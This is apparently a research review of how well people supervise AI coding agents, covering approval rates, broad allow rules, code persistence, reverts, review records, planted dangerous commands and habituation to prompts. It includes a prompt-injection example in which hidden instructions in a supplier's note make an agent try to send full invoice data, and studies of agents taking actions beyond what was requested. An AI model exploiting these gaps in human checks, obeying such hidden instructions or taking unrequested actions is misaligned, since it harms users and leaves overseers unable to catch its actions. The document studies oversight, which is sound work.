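*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do while an agent is running. The researchers first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Most therefore did both, and the same person could watch one turn closely and be away for the next.

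One interviewee caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But watching often didn't help, because people found the agent's running commentary hard to follow. Another interviewee, who had no technical background, couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and basically trusted it. A user like that could watch for an hour without interrupting, so a lack of interruptions doesn't show that no one was watching.

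Pu and colleagues observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or build small web applications. In the ordinary interface, where the median wait was 76 seconds, participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. The time on the agent's tab wasn't all supervision either, since one participant kept the tab open to monitor the agent but picked up a phone.

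In the other half of the experiment, participants had a side panel that listed decisions the agent had made without being told to. They left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Six participants said the panel helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said it had allowed them to intervene, whereas in the ordinary interface they did not understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished product. How often people interrupt therefore depends partly on how clearly the interface shows the agent's work.

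The researchers chose small tasks, and participants shared their screens and thought aloud, so 35% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. People may well have stayed on the tab more than they would have alone. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a user is watching whenever an agent is running.

Heavy users often run several agents at once, which gives them another reason to look away. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that, over 28 days, 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users started a new agent chat while another agent was running, and 40.4% did so while at least two others were running. Among users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the figures were 25.2% and 3.1%.

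A person running three agents can't read all of their output as it appears. If Anthropic's experienced users also run several agents at once, many of their interruptions may happen when they occasionally check on each one. Occasional checks can be a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to reverse, but they leave long stretches when the user wouldn't see a harmful action.

### Human involvement in other companies' agents

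Anthropic couldn't measure interruptions for agents that other companies had built. Instead, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude estimate from the context whether a human was involved. Claude judged that 73% of the calls had some form of human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

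Anthropic suggests two reasons for the drop. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic couldn't test the second explanation because the API data don't show how experienced the users are.

The researchers call these estimates upper bounds because their manual check found that Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a human when none was involved, but was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent's job was to moderate or analyse it. If Claude was wrong about one in ten of the calls it labelled as involving a human, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%.

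The limit applies only to involvement visible in the transcript. Anthropic also notes that a customer's staff might review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see. Counting that review could push the true share above 73%. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, so later review could still be useful in most cases.

A person can also be involved without checking the particular action in the sample, for example by giving the agent instructions or answering its questions. The 73% is best read as an estimate of how often a human took some part in the process, and it does not directly measure how often that human would have caught a mistake.

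### Allow rules and bypassed permissions

Anthropic published more recent figures on users' settings in its August post about auto mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

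A narrow allow rule, such as one for the harmless `git status`, is a sensible way to remove many pointless prompts. But Anthropic found that many of the rules were extremely broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing a programming-language interpreter such as Python. A rule for Python is almost as permissive as a rule for everything, because the agent can write a Python script that deletes files or sends data elsewhere and then run it without asking. Auto mode ignores such rules for this reason.

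The post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all active users wrote a very broad rule. Either way, a large minority had given up most of their chances to refuse a shell command before it ran, perhaps without realising how much their rule covered.

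Anthropic presents these settings as part of the same pattern as its high approval rate. They are firmer evidence than approvals that users didn't review a command at a prompt, since no prompt appeared, but no better evidence of whether users checked the work afterward. A developer may bypass permissions and follow the output line by line, or work on a disposable copy of a project and inspect only the result. The 49.5% and 62% also count people who had used a setting at least once, so they don't show how much of the agent's work ran without a prompt.

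## Do later edits and reverts show that someone checked?

A developer who runs an agent without approval prompts can still check and correct its code afterwards. Corrections change what the agent wrote, so persistence, meaning how much of the agent's code stays unchanged, could reveal checks that approval logs miss. In the GitHub study by Ziegler and colleagues, persistence had almost no correlation with how productive programmers felt, but that result doesn't establish whether persistence can reveal checking.

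### How to compute persistence

Persistence is the share of the lines or characters the agent wrote that have a match in the file later, for example after ten minutes or when the developer next makes a commit (a saved set of changes). One common tool for finding matches is `difflib`, a part of Python that finds the longest stretch of text the two versions share and then repeats the search on either side of it.

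Suppose an agent writes this function, which is meant to delete log files older than a given number of days:

```
def delete_old_logs(folder, days):
    limit = time.time() - days * 86400
    for f in os.scandir(folder):
        if f.stat().st_mtime > limit:
            os.remove(f.path)
```

The comparison in the fourth line is reversed, so the function deletes every file changed since the cut-off and keeps the old ones.

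| What the developer does next | Lines unchanged | Characters unchanged | What the function deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | The newest logs |
| Renames `f` to `entry` | 40% | 98% | The newest logs |
| Changes `>` to `<` | 80% | 99% | The oldest logs, as intended |

Renaming the variable changes three of the five lines, so the score falls to 40% even though the function behaves the same. Fixing the serious bug lowers the score by only 20 points, and leaving the bug in keeps it at 100%. Matching by character instead of by line nearly removes the penalty for renaming, but then fixing the bug barely changes the score either.

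Over months, researchers follow each line through the history of a repository, the store that holds a project's code and all its past versions. They have to allow for lines that joined the project recently and have had less time to change. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates at each moment when somebody changed a line:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all such moments up to *t*,

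where *d* is the number of lines changed at that moment and *n* is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it. Suppose a project adds 100 lines and developers change 10 of them on day 10. Another 40 are so new that the data end on their 20th day. On day 30, developers change 5 of the remaining 50. Estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Simply counting 15 changes in 100 lines would give 85%, because it treats the 40 newest lines as if they had lasted the full 30 days.

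The result also depends on how the program recognises a line. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked the same 276,314 lines in several ways. Following each line by its position in the file suggested that developers had changed 64.5% of the human-written lines. Following the line itself, even when it moved or its file was renamed, gave 29.0%. In a manual check, only 35.9% of the changes reported by the position method had really happened.

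### Strong acceptance

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to adjust acceptance rates to account for later edits. The service, from Red Hat and IBM, writes tasks in Ansible, a language for automating the administration of computers. The paper analysed 62,099 suggestions made to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day.

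| What the user did | Suggestions | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and left unedited | 24,811 | 40.0% |
| Accepted and edited less than 50% | 5,672 | 9.1% |
| Accepted, then changed the module without a major edit | 306 | 0.5% |
| Accepted and edited 50% or more | 2,713 | 4.4% |
| Accepted, then deleted | 7,436 | 12.0% |
| Did not accept | 21,161 | 34.1% |

The plain acceptance rate was 65.9%, but Sahoo and colleagues found it misleading because it counts suggestions that the user deletes or largely rewrites a moment later. Their "strong acceptance" rate, which counts only the first two rows, was 49.1%. It excludes any suggestion whose module the user changed, because the rest of a task depends on the module, which determines what the task does.

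Strong acceptance is a better measure of how much of the output people used, but it doesn't show what they checked. Users deleted 18.2% of the suggestions they had accepted, and Sahoo and colleagues couldn't tell why. They suggest that some users found the grey preview text hard to read, so they accepted the code, read it properly and then deleted it. Others may have been trying different prompts and discarding the results, possibly without checking them.

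The 50% threshold and the module rule also treat some harmless edits as rejections. Users edited the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they shortened a full name such as `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, which means the same thing. But a task that a user accepted without reading and never opened again counts as strongly accepted.

### Survival in session logs

Agents complicate the calculation because they rewrite their own work. Baumann and colleagues replayed every file edit in their coding-agent logs and labelled each line by its origin. They calculated two rates:

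- Coding efficiency is the number of agent lines in the commit divided by all the lines the agent wrote along the way.
- The survival rate is the number of agent lines in the commit divided by the agent lines that were left when the agent had finished.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the developer objects to 40 of them, and the agent replaces those with 40 new ones. The developer then deletes 10 lines and commits the other 90. Coding efficiency is 90/140, or 64%, while the survival rate is 90/100, or 90%. The survival rate leaves out the developer's objection, which was a clear sign of checking. Baumann and colleagues observe that agents typically rewrite their own code because a user has pushed back.

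About 48% of the sessions in the collection could be linked clearly to a commit. Across those sessions, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. Most of the lost code was lines that the developer chose not to commit, which made up 29.8% of everything the agents wrote. These figures probably overstate survival, because a developer who abandons all of an agent's work never commits the log, so the most complete rejections are missing from the data.

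Coding efficiency, the share of the agent's code that survived, was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure could come from better-targeted output or "may reflect lower user scrutiny". An automatic security scan gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the mixed sessions. But the two kinds of session may have involved different kinds of software, and users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both.

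Coding efficiency also rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59.4% in September. Agents improved over those months, many more projects joined the collection, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell. Any of these could have raised the figure without a change in how carefully people read the code.

### Survival and reverts in public repositories

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans', with each pull request weighted equally. The pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, so the agents were much weaker than today's.

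The lower figure for agents could mean that their code was better or that people looked at it less. Rahman and colleagues similarly note that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. They reasoned that if defects in agent code were surfacing late, bug fixes would make up a larger share of the changes to it. In their later study, after correcting for classification errors, they estimated that about one in four changes fixed a defect, for agent and human code alike. This is some evidence that agent code didn't contain an unusual number of hidden bugs, though the estimate could include only bugs that someone found during the study.

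About three-quarters of the changes had some other main purpose, such as adding a feature, and some were purely cosmetic. In one project, a single commit was the first to alter 128 lines written by Devin, an autonomous coding agent. The commit was meant to make the code's style pass an automated check, and 111 of the 128 changes did not alter the code's structure. A persistence score would still fall for all 128 lines.

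A few large contributions can dominate such figures. In the later study by Rahman and colleagues, one pull request supplied 41.7% of Devin's lines, and later commits changed only 4.8% of that code. The estimated rate of change for Devin's lines was about 10% below that for human lines with this pull request included and about 40% above it with the pull request excluded, but neither difference was statistically significant.

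*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for a narrower event, a verified fix to the same file within 30 days of the merge. According to Rahman and colleagues, that study found that the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones, and that the same agent made 69.6% of the fixes. A careful reader, a failed test or a user's complaint could have led to a fix, so it doesn't show that anyone checked the code before merging it.

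A revert undoes a whole change, so it is less ambiguous than an edit, which might only rename a variable. Reverts are also rare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. Among other coding agents, Aider's revert rate was 82% below the human rate and OpenHands's was 34% above it. A revert is good evidence that someone decided the change was unwanted, though perhaps only after it had caused trouble. The 98.9% of Claude Code's commits that were not reverted include both commits that people examined and commits that nobody opened. If a team stopped checking, its revert rate could fall.

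### Does a missing comment mean a missing review?

Pull requests seem to offer a more direct record of checking, since reviewers can comment on the code before it is merged. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same projects over the same period. The times below are averages across their groups of contributors.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged pull requests | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
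|---|---|---|---|
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| A person, with no recorded agent | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |

The first two rows suggest that projects accepted AI-co-authored code with little checking. The third row weakens that explanation, because people nearly always responded when the agent itself opened the pull request. Gao and colleagues did not investigate the reasons, but they suspect that people used agents mainly for easy tasks, which would need less discussion.

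People may also have reviewed the code somewhere else. With Codex in 2025, a developer normally started a task and reviewed the result before opening the pull request. With GitHub Copilot's agent, a developer assigned it an issue and reviewed the work afterwards. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 29 of the 49 from Copilot, the agent had revised its work after feedback or a reviewer had added commits, compared with only one of the 167 from Codex. Codex users may have checked less, or they may have finished checking before the public record began.

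Merge times are also uncertain evidence of checking. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that the median merged pull request from an agent took 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for human ones. Someone seeing a long change for the first time could not review it in two minutes, but a developer who had already read it could merge it in that time.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests, but they caution that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a comment. Within the same projects, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, compared with the 59-point gap in Gao and colleagues' data. The two studies used different sets of human pull requests and counted feedback differently,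 and Gao's figures cover only merged work, so the gap depends heavily on the method.

A comment doesn't prove that someone reviewed the code either. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests in that comparison were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error. Duma and colleagues put most of the others in a single "human review" category, which includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have read the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have needed more repairs.

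### Four ways to reach the same score

Code may stay the same or change whether or not someone checked it. A persistence score measures only whether code was kept or changed, not whether someone checked it.

Suppose two teams each accept 100 agent edits. The first team checks 50 and changes 20 of them as a result. It also changes 5 unchecked edits for other reasons. The second team checks only 10 and changes 4 as a result, but it later changes 21 of the other 90 because of a new style rule and a new feature. Each team leaves 75 edits unchanged, a persistence of 75%, although the first team checked five times as many.

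More detailed records would help to separate the cases. The log-deleting function from earlier shows what an analyst would look for.

| Case | What happened | Score | Extra records that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and kept | The developer read a correct version of the function and left it alone | High | The developer opened the change or ran the function on test files before committing it |
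| Checked and changed | The developer noticed the wrong sign and corrected it | Lower | The same developer edited that line soon after opening it, before any failure |
| Unchecked and kept | Nobody opened the function | High | No sign that anyone opened the change or tested it |
| Unchecked and changed later for another reason | A colleague renamed the variable three weeks later | Lower | A different person or a formatting tool made the edit, as part of unrelated work |

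In the later study by Rahman and colleagues, human accounts made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' code, or 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author are counted as agent work. However, the person who edits a line is often not the person who accepted it.

The timing of an edit can also help show whether someone checked, though it is imperfect evidence. An edit made a minute after acceptance is more likely to follow from reading than one made two months later. The early edit may also be a check that the developer had postponed, since programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues edited suggestions much more often when they had put off checking them. But an early edit can also just continue the task. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days, and in 14 of 20 cases that Rahman and colleagues examined, it was continuing the original work.

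The event just before an edit is often the best evidence of how a mistake was found. Suppose an agent writes a function to delete old logs, but a wrong sign makes it delete recent ones. If the developer runs it on a folder of test files, sees the wrong ones disappear and then corrects the sign, the record shows that the developer checked the function and found the mistake. If an automated test fails first, the test caught the mistake, and the developer may not have read the line before then. If the edit follows a report that last week's logs are missing, no one caught the mistake before the function deleted real logs.

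These records give better evidence of why code changed than of why it stayed the same. They show an edit's author, time and often its trigger, but have no such details for a line that nobody changed. A log might show that the developer opened the file, but not that they read a particular line. Even if the log doesn't show them opening it, they could have read the code on a colleague's screen. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they sometimes review an agent's work only after it has finished. If they find nothing wrong, that review may leave no trace in the code.

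### Actions that leave nothing to edit

Persistence applies only to output that stays where the user can change it. Of the two million tool calls that Baumann and colleagues collected, about 16% edited or wrote files, and another 14.7% only read them. More than 45% were shell commands. Some of these also change files, but many just display information or run a program.

Suppose an agent looking for a bug opens a file that contains the password to a customer database, and the harness sends the password to the model. If the agent writes no lines, persistence is undefined. If it also fixes the bug in 20 lines and the developer keeps them all, persistence is 100%, whether or not anyone noticed that it had opened the file.

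Counts of edits and reverts can also miss corrections to messages. If an agent emails a customer the wrong price, the user can't edit the copy in the customer's inbox. A user who spots the mistake may send a second email or call the customer, and the count would include neither.

A leaked secret can produce a record that looks like successful supervision. Suppose an agent puts a private access key in a public repository, and the developer notices an hour later and deletes the line. Persistence for that line is 0%, and the history shows a prompt human correction. But anyone could have copied the key during that hour, and it remains visible in the project's earlier versions. The developer has to cancel the key with its issuer, and the code's history won't show whether they did.

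## How often do people refuse a dangerous action planted among routine ones?

Researchers can directly measure how often people refuse a dangerous action by planting one among routine ones. They then know which permission prompt was dangerous, which an ordinary log doesn't record.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the results of a test in its August 2026 post about auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

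Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the planted command, a catch rate of 13.6% (with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way). The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The post doesn't report how often the testers refused routine commands, which matters because someone who refuses prompts at random will catch a few dangerous ones by luck. Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused routine commands at the same rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a routine one, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

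### How many testers read the command?

If people who don't read a prompt always approve it, then

catch rate = share who read the prompt × chance that a reader refuses it.

A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that 13.6% of testers read the command and all of them refused it, or equally that 27% read it and half of those refused. In principle, every tester could have read it and 86.4% approved it. But if a majority read the command, at most about 27% of those readers refused it, which would be surprising for something clearly dangerous.

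Other studies give some idea of how often people refuse a bad command when they are looking for one. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players knew that some of the commands were threats, and about 34% were. The average player still missed a third of the threats, though players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine.

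If the testers who read Anthropic's planted command refused it as often as players refused obviously destructive commands (88%), about 15% of testers read it. At the players' average refusal rate for all threats, about 21% did. Both estimates are probably too low, because players were expecting attacks and testers may not have been. Players were suspicious enough to block `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time. Less suspicious testers may have read the planted command and let it through more often.

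Whether people refuse also depends on the command. Anthropic's testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116), so some were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. In the game, the threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs a script stored in the project, which in this case sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history just above the prompt, but the prompt itself showed nothing wrong.

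In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) more directly separated whether people checked an agent's work from whether they caught its faults. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent and planted faults in some of its code. The faulty code passed the automatic checks that participants had to run, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. One billing function ignored refunds. Participants could test it with a cancelled charge and see nothing wrong, but a charge and an equal refund would wrongly leave a nonzero balance.

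| Stage | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
| The participant produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| The participant fixed the fault, including two cases found in other ways | 28 |

The catch rate was 28/71, or 39%, counting a repair as a catch. Participants did extra checking 92% of the time, and that checking led to a repair 43% of the time, so the 39% catch rate does not mean that most participants failed to check.

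Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately chose hard-to-see faults, so their 43% figure is a poor estimate for an obviously dangerous command. In Anthropic's experiment, it is more likely that most people who approved the command hadn't read it. The main reason to doubt this is that the testers may not have cared what the command did.

### What the testers had at stake

The catch rate in ordinary work may be higher than 13.6%. The testers had no project of their own in the test environment, so a destructive command threatened nothing they valued. A tester could have understood the command and approved it anyway, perhaps assuming that the vendor had taken precautions. A developer with a week of unsaved work in the folder would have a much stronger reason to refuse, and would know better which files mattered. But the ordinary catch rate could also be lower, since people often take more care when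 they know someone is evaluating them.

It is also unclear how much programming the testers knew. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Someone with little programming experience could read a command carefully without recognising the danger.

Another experiment also found low figures. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of those who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% later reported noticing anything questionable, compared with 25.0% of those who saw an alert that interrupted their work.

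### Do people stop reading as prompts accumulate?

The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% looks like habituation. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat over the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. If testers who read the command also remained equally likely to refuse it, the share who read it fell by about 70%.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Only testers with long sessions could see the command after 50 prompts, and they may have been the ones who clicked quickly all along. For example, if careful testers always had a 20% chance of refusing and hasty ones a 5% chance, an early group that was 80% careful would refuse 17% of the time. A late group made up entirely of hasty testers would refuse 5% of the time, even though nobody's attention had changed. A fairer comparison would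 include only testers who answered more than 50 prompts, with each randomly assigned to see the command early or late.

Research on older security warnings gives better evidence that attention falls. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the same students for three weeks. Each weekday, the students chose three apps from an online store that displayed the permissions each app requested, then installed them on their own Android phones. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting.

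The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. About a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for one group, while its colours, symbols and animations kept changing for the other.

| Appearance of the warning | Forbidden permissions refused at the start | Refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
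| Changing | 87% | 76% |

The study followed individual students over time, so changes in who took part can explain little of the decline. Students in both groups could have grown bored with the task or learned that installing a forbidden app did them no harm. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, the 21-point gap at the end suggests that part of the decline came from the warning looking familiar.

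Vance and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 15 people who viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and the students with the app store were also more likely to refuse a forbidden permission after a day or more without warnings. Agent users may similarly catch more dangerous actions on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon, so testing them at only one of those times could be misleading.

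Habituation can also appear within a single session. Vance and colleagues summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same message many times and then changed its contents. In the first, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, the researchers varied how often the message appeared, and people who saw it more often were about a third as likely to notice the change immediately. Because the researchers set the number of exposures, the result can't come from careless people choosing longer sessions. Habituation therefore probably caused some of the fall in Anthropic's experiment, but these results don't show how much.

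Attention may drop even faster after a success. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants some code that visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after such a failure, but in 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most a hint.

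### Actions that go beyond the request

People can catch a much higher share of bad actions when those actions are common and judging them is their only job. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

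One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the request. Participants in a third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

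| How decisions were made | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant decided on every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| An automated reviewer decided on some and passed on the rest | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| The participant's own rules decided, or sent the action back as a prompt | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds, including writing the rules |

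Participants who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, but few of those actions ran because a rule allowed them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask first", so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

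This approval rate partly reflects which prompts remained, because some participants had chosen "never" for a category, and so the people most opposed to those actions no longer saw prompts about them. But the 40% in the table already counts actions that a "never" rule blocked, and it is still 20 points below the first group's figure. Yan couldn't determine why. Recruitment was also uneven, because some people in the rules group joined after random assignment ended. Among participants who joined before then, the gap was similar, at 25 points, though only 16 of them were in the rules group.

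People who approve an action they didn't request may still have read the prompt. In the group that decided on every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People clicking by reflex would have approved both about equally often. If people who don't read always approve, at least 79% of this group must have read the prompt about the public post. Many of them probably also read the one about the airport and approved the call because they thought it was a good idea.

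There is also some evidence of lapses. Before the simulated day, participants were asked what an assistant should do in similar situations. In the rules group, 56 prompts concerned unrequested actions of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, forgotten their earlier view, or paid too little attention to the prompt.

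The 60% can't be compared directly with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study went beyond the request, and participants were told that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". The prompts were also in plain language, and the session was too short for much habituation. Nobody ran both tests on the same people, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

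### Were slower decisions more accurate?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four interfaces for presenting approval requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each received 12 requests, half of them malicious. Twenty volunteers used each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
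|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would cause | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Across the first three interfaces, the catch rate rose with decision time. Reviewers using the fourth interface were about five seconds faster than those using the third, yet they refused more of the unsafe requests. The difference in refusals could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points in favour of the fourth interface, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it.

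Even the rise across the first three doesn't show that a person who takes longer over a given prompt will judge it better. Reviewers with more text had more to read, but they also had evidence that the others lacked. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note then cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv` and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so a reviewer who saw only the request could study it for ten minutes without finding the problem.

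The other experiments have similar complications. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the fault. In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action averaged 7.9 seconds per prompt, while those with an automated reviewer averaged 12.0 seconds and blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. The automated reviewer had already handled eight of the easier decisions, so the two averages cover different prompts.

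Hossain and colleagues warn that their catch rates may not hold where malicious requests are rare, because habituation then becomes the main risk. A volunteer who expects every other request to be malicious has much more reason to spend half a minute on each than a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

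Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain severe, unrequested harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic's post doesn't explain why the systems flagged a session or give the share flagged in each mode.

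Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen it according to the risk. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work in manual sessions, so mistakes there are more likely to be severe. Manual sessions could therefore have a higher rate of severe harm even if manual approval caught more bad actions than auto mode did.

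The 6.3% and 2.4% also don't measure how many harmful actions people refused, because a refused action does no harm and wouldn't count. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt because an allow rule permitted them. The comparison is still evidence that severe harm occurs in sessions with manual approval. To find out which mode prevents more severe harm, Anthropic would have to assign similar work to the two modes at random and count the harm in every session, flagged or not.

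## Do users' own accounts agree with the logs?

Two 2026 studies asked developers how they check an agent's actions, but neither compared the answers with logs of what those developers had done. Evidence on how far to trust such answers comes from a 2025 trial that recorded developers' screens and from research that questioned people immediately after they responded to a browser prompt.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

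For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They recruited respondents in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. About half of the respondents used agents daily, and 64% lived in the United States. The researchers sought a range of experiences rather than a representative sample.

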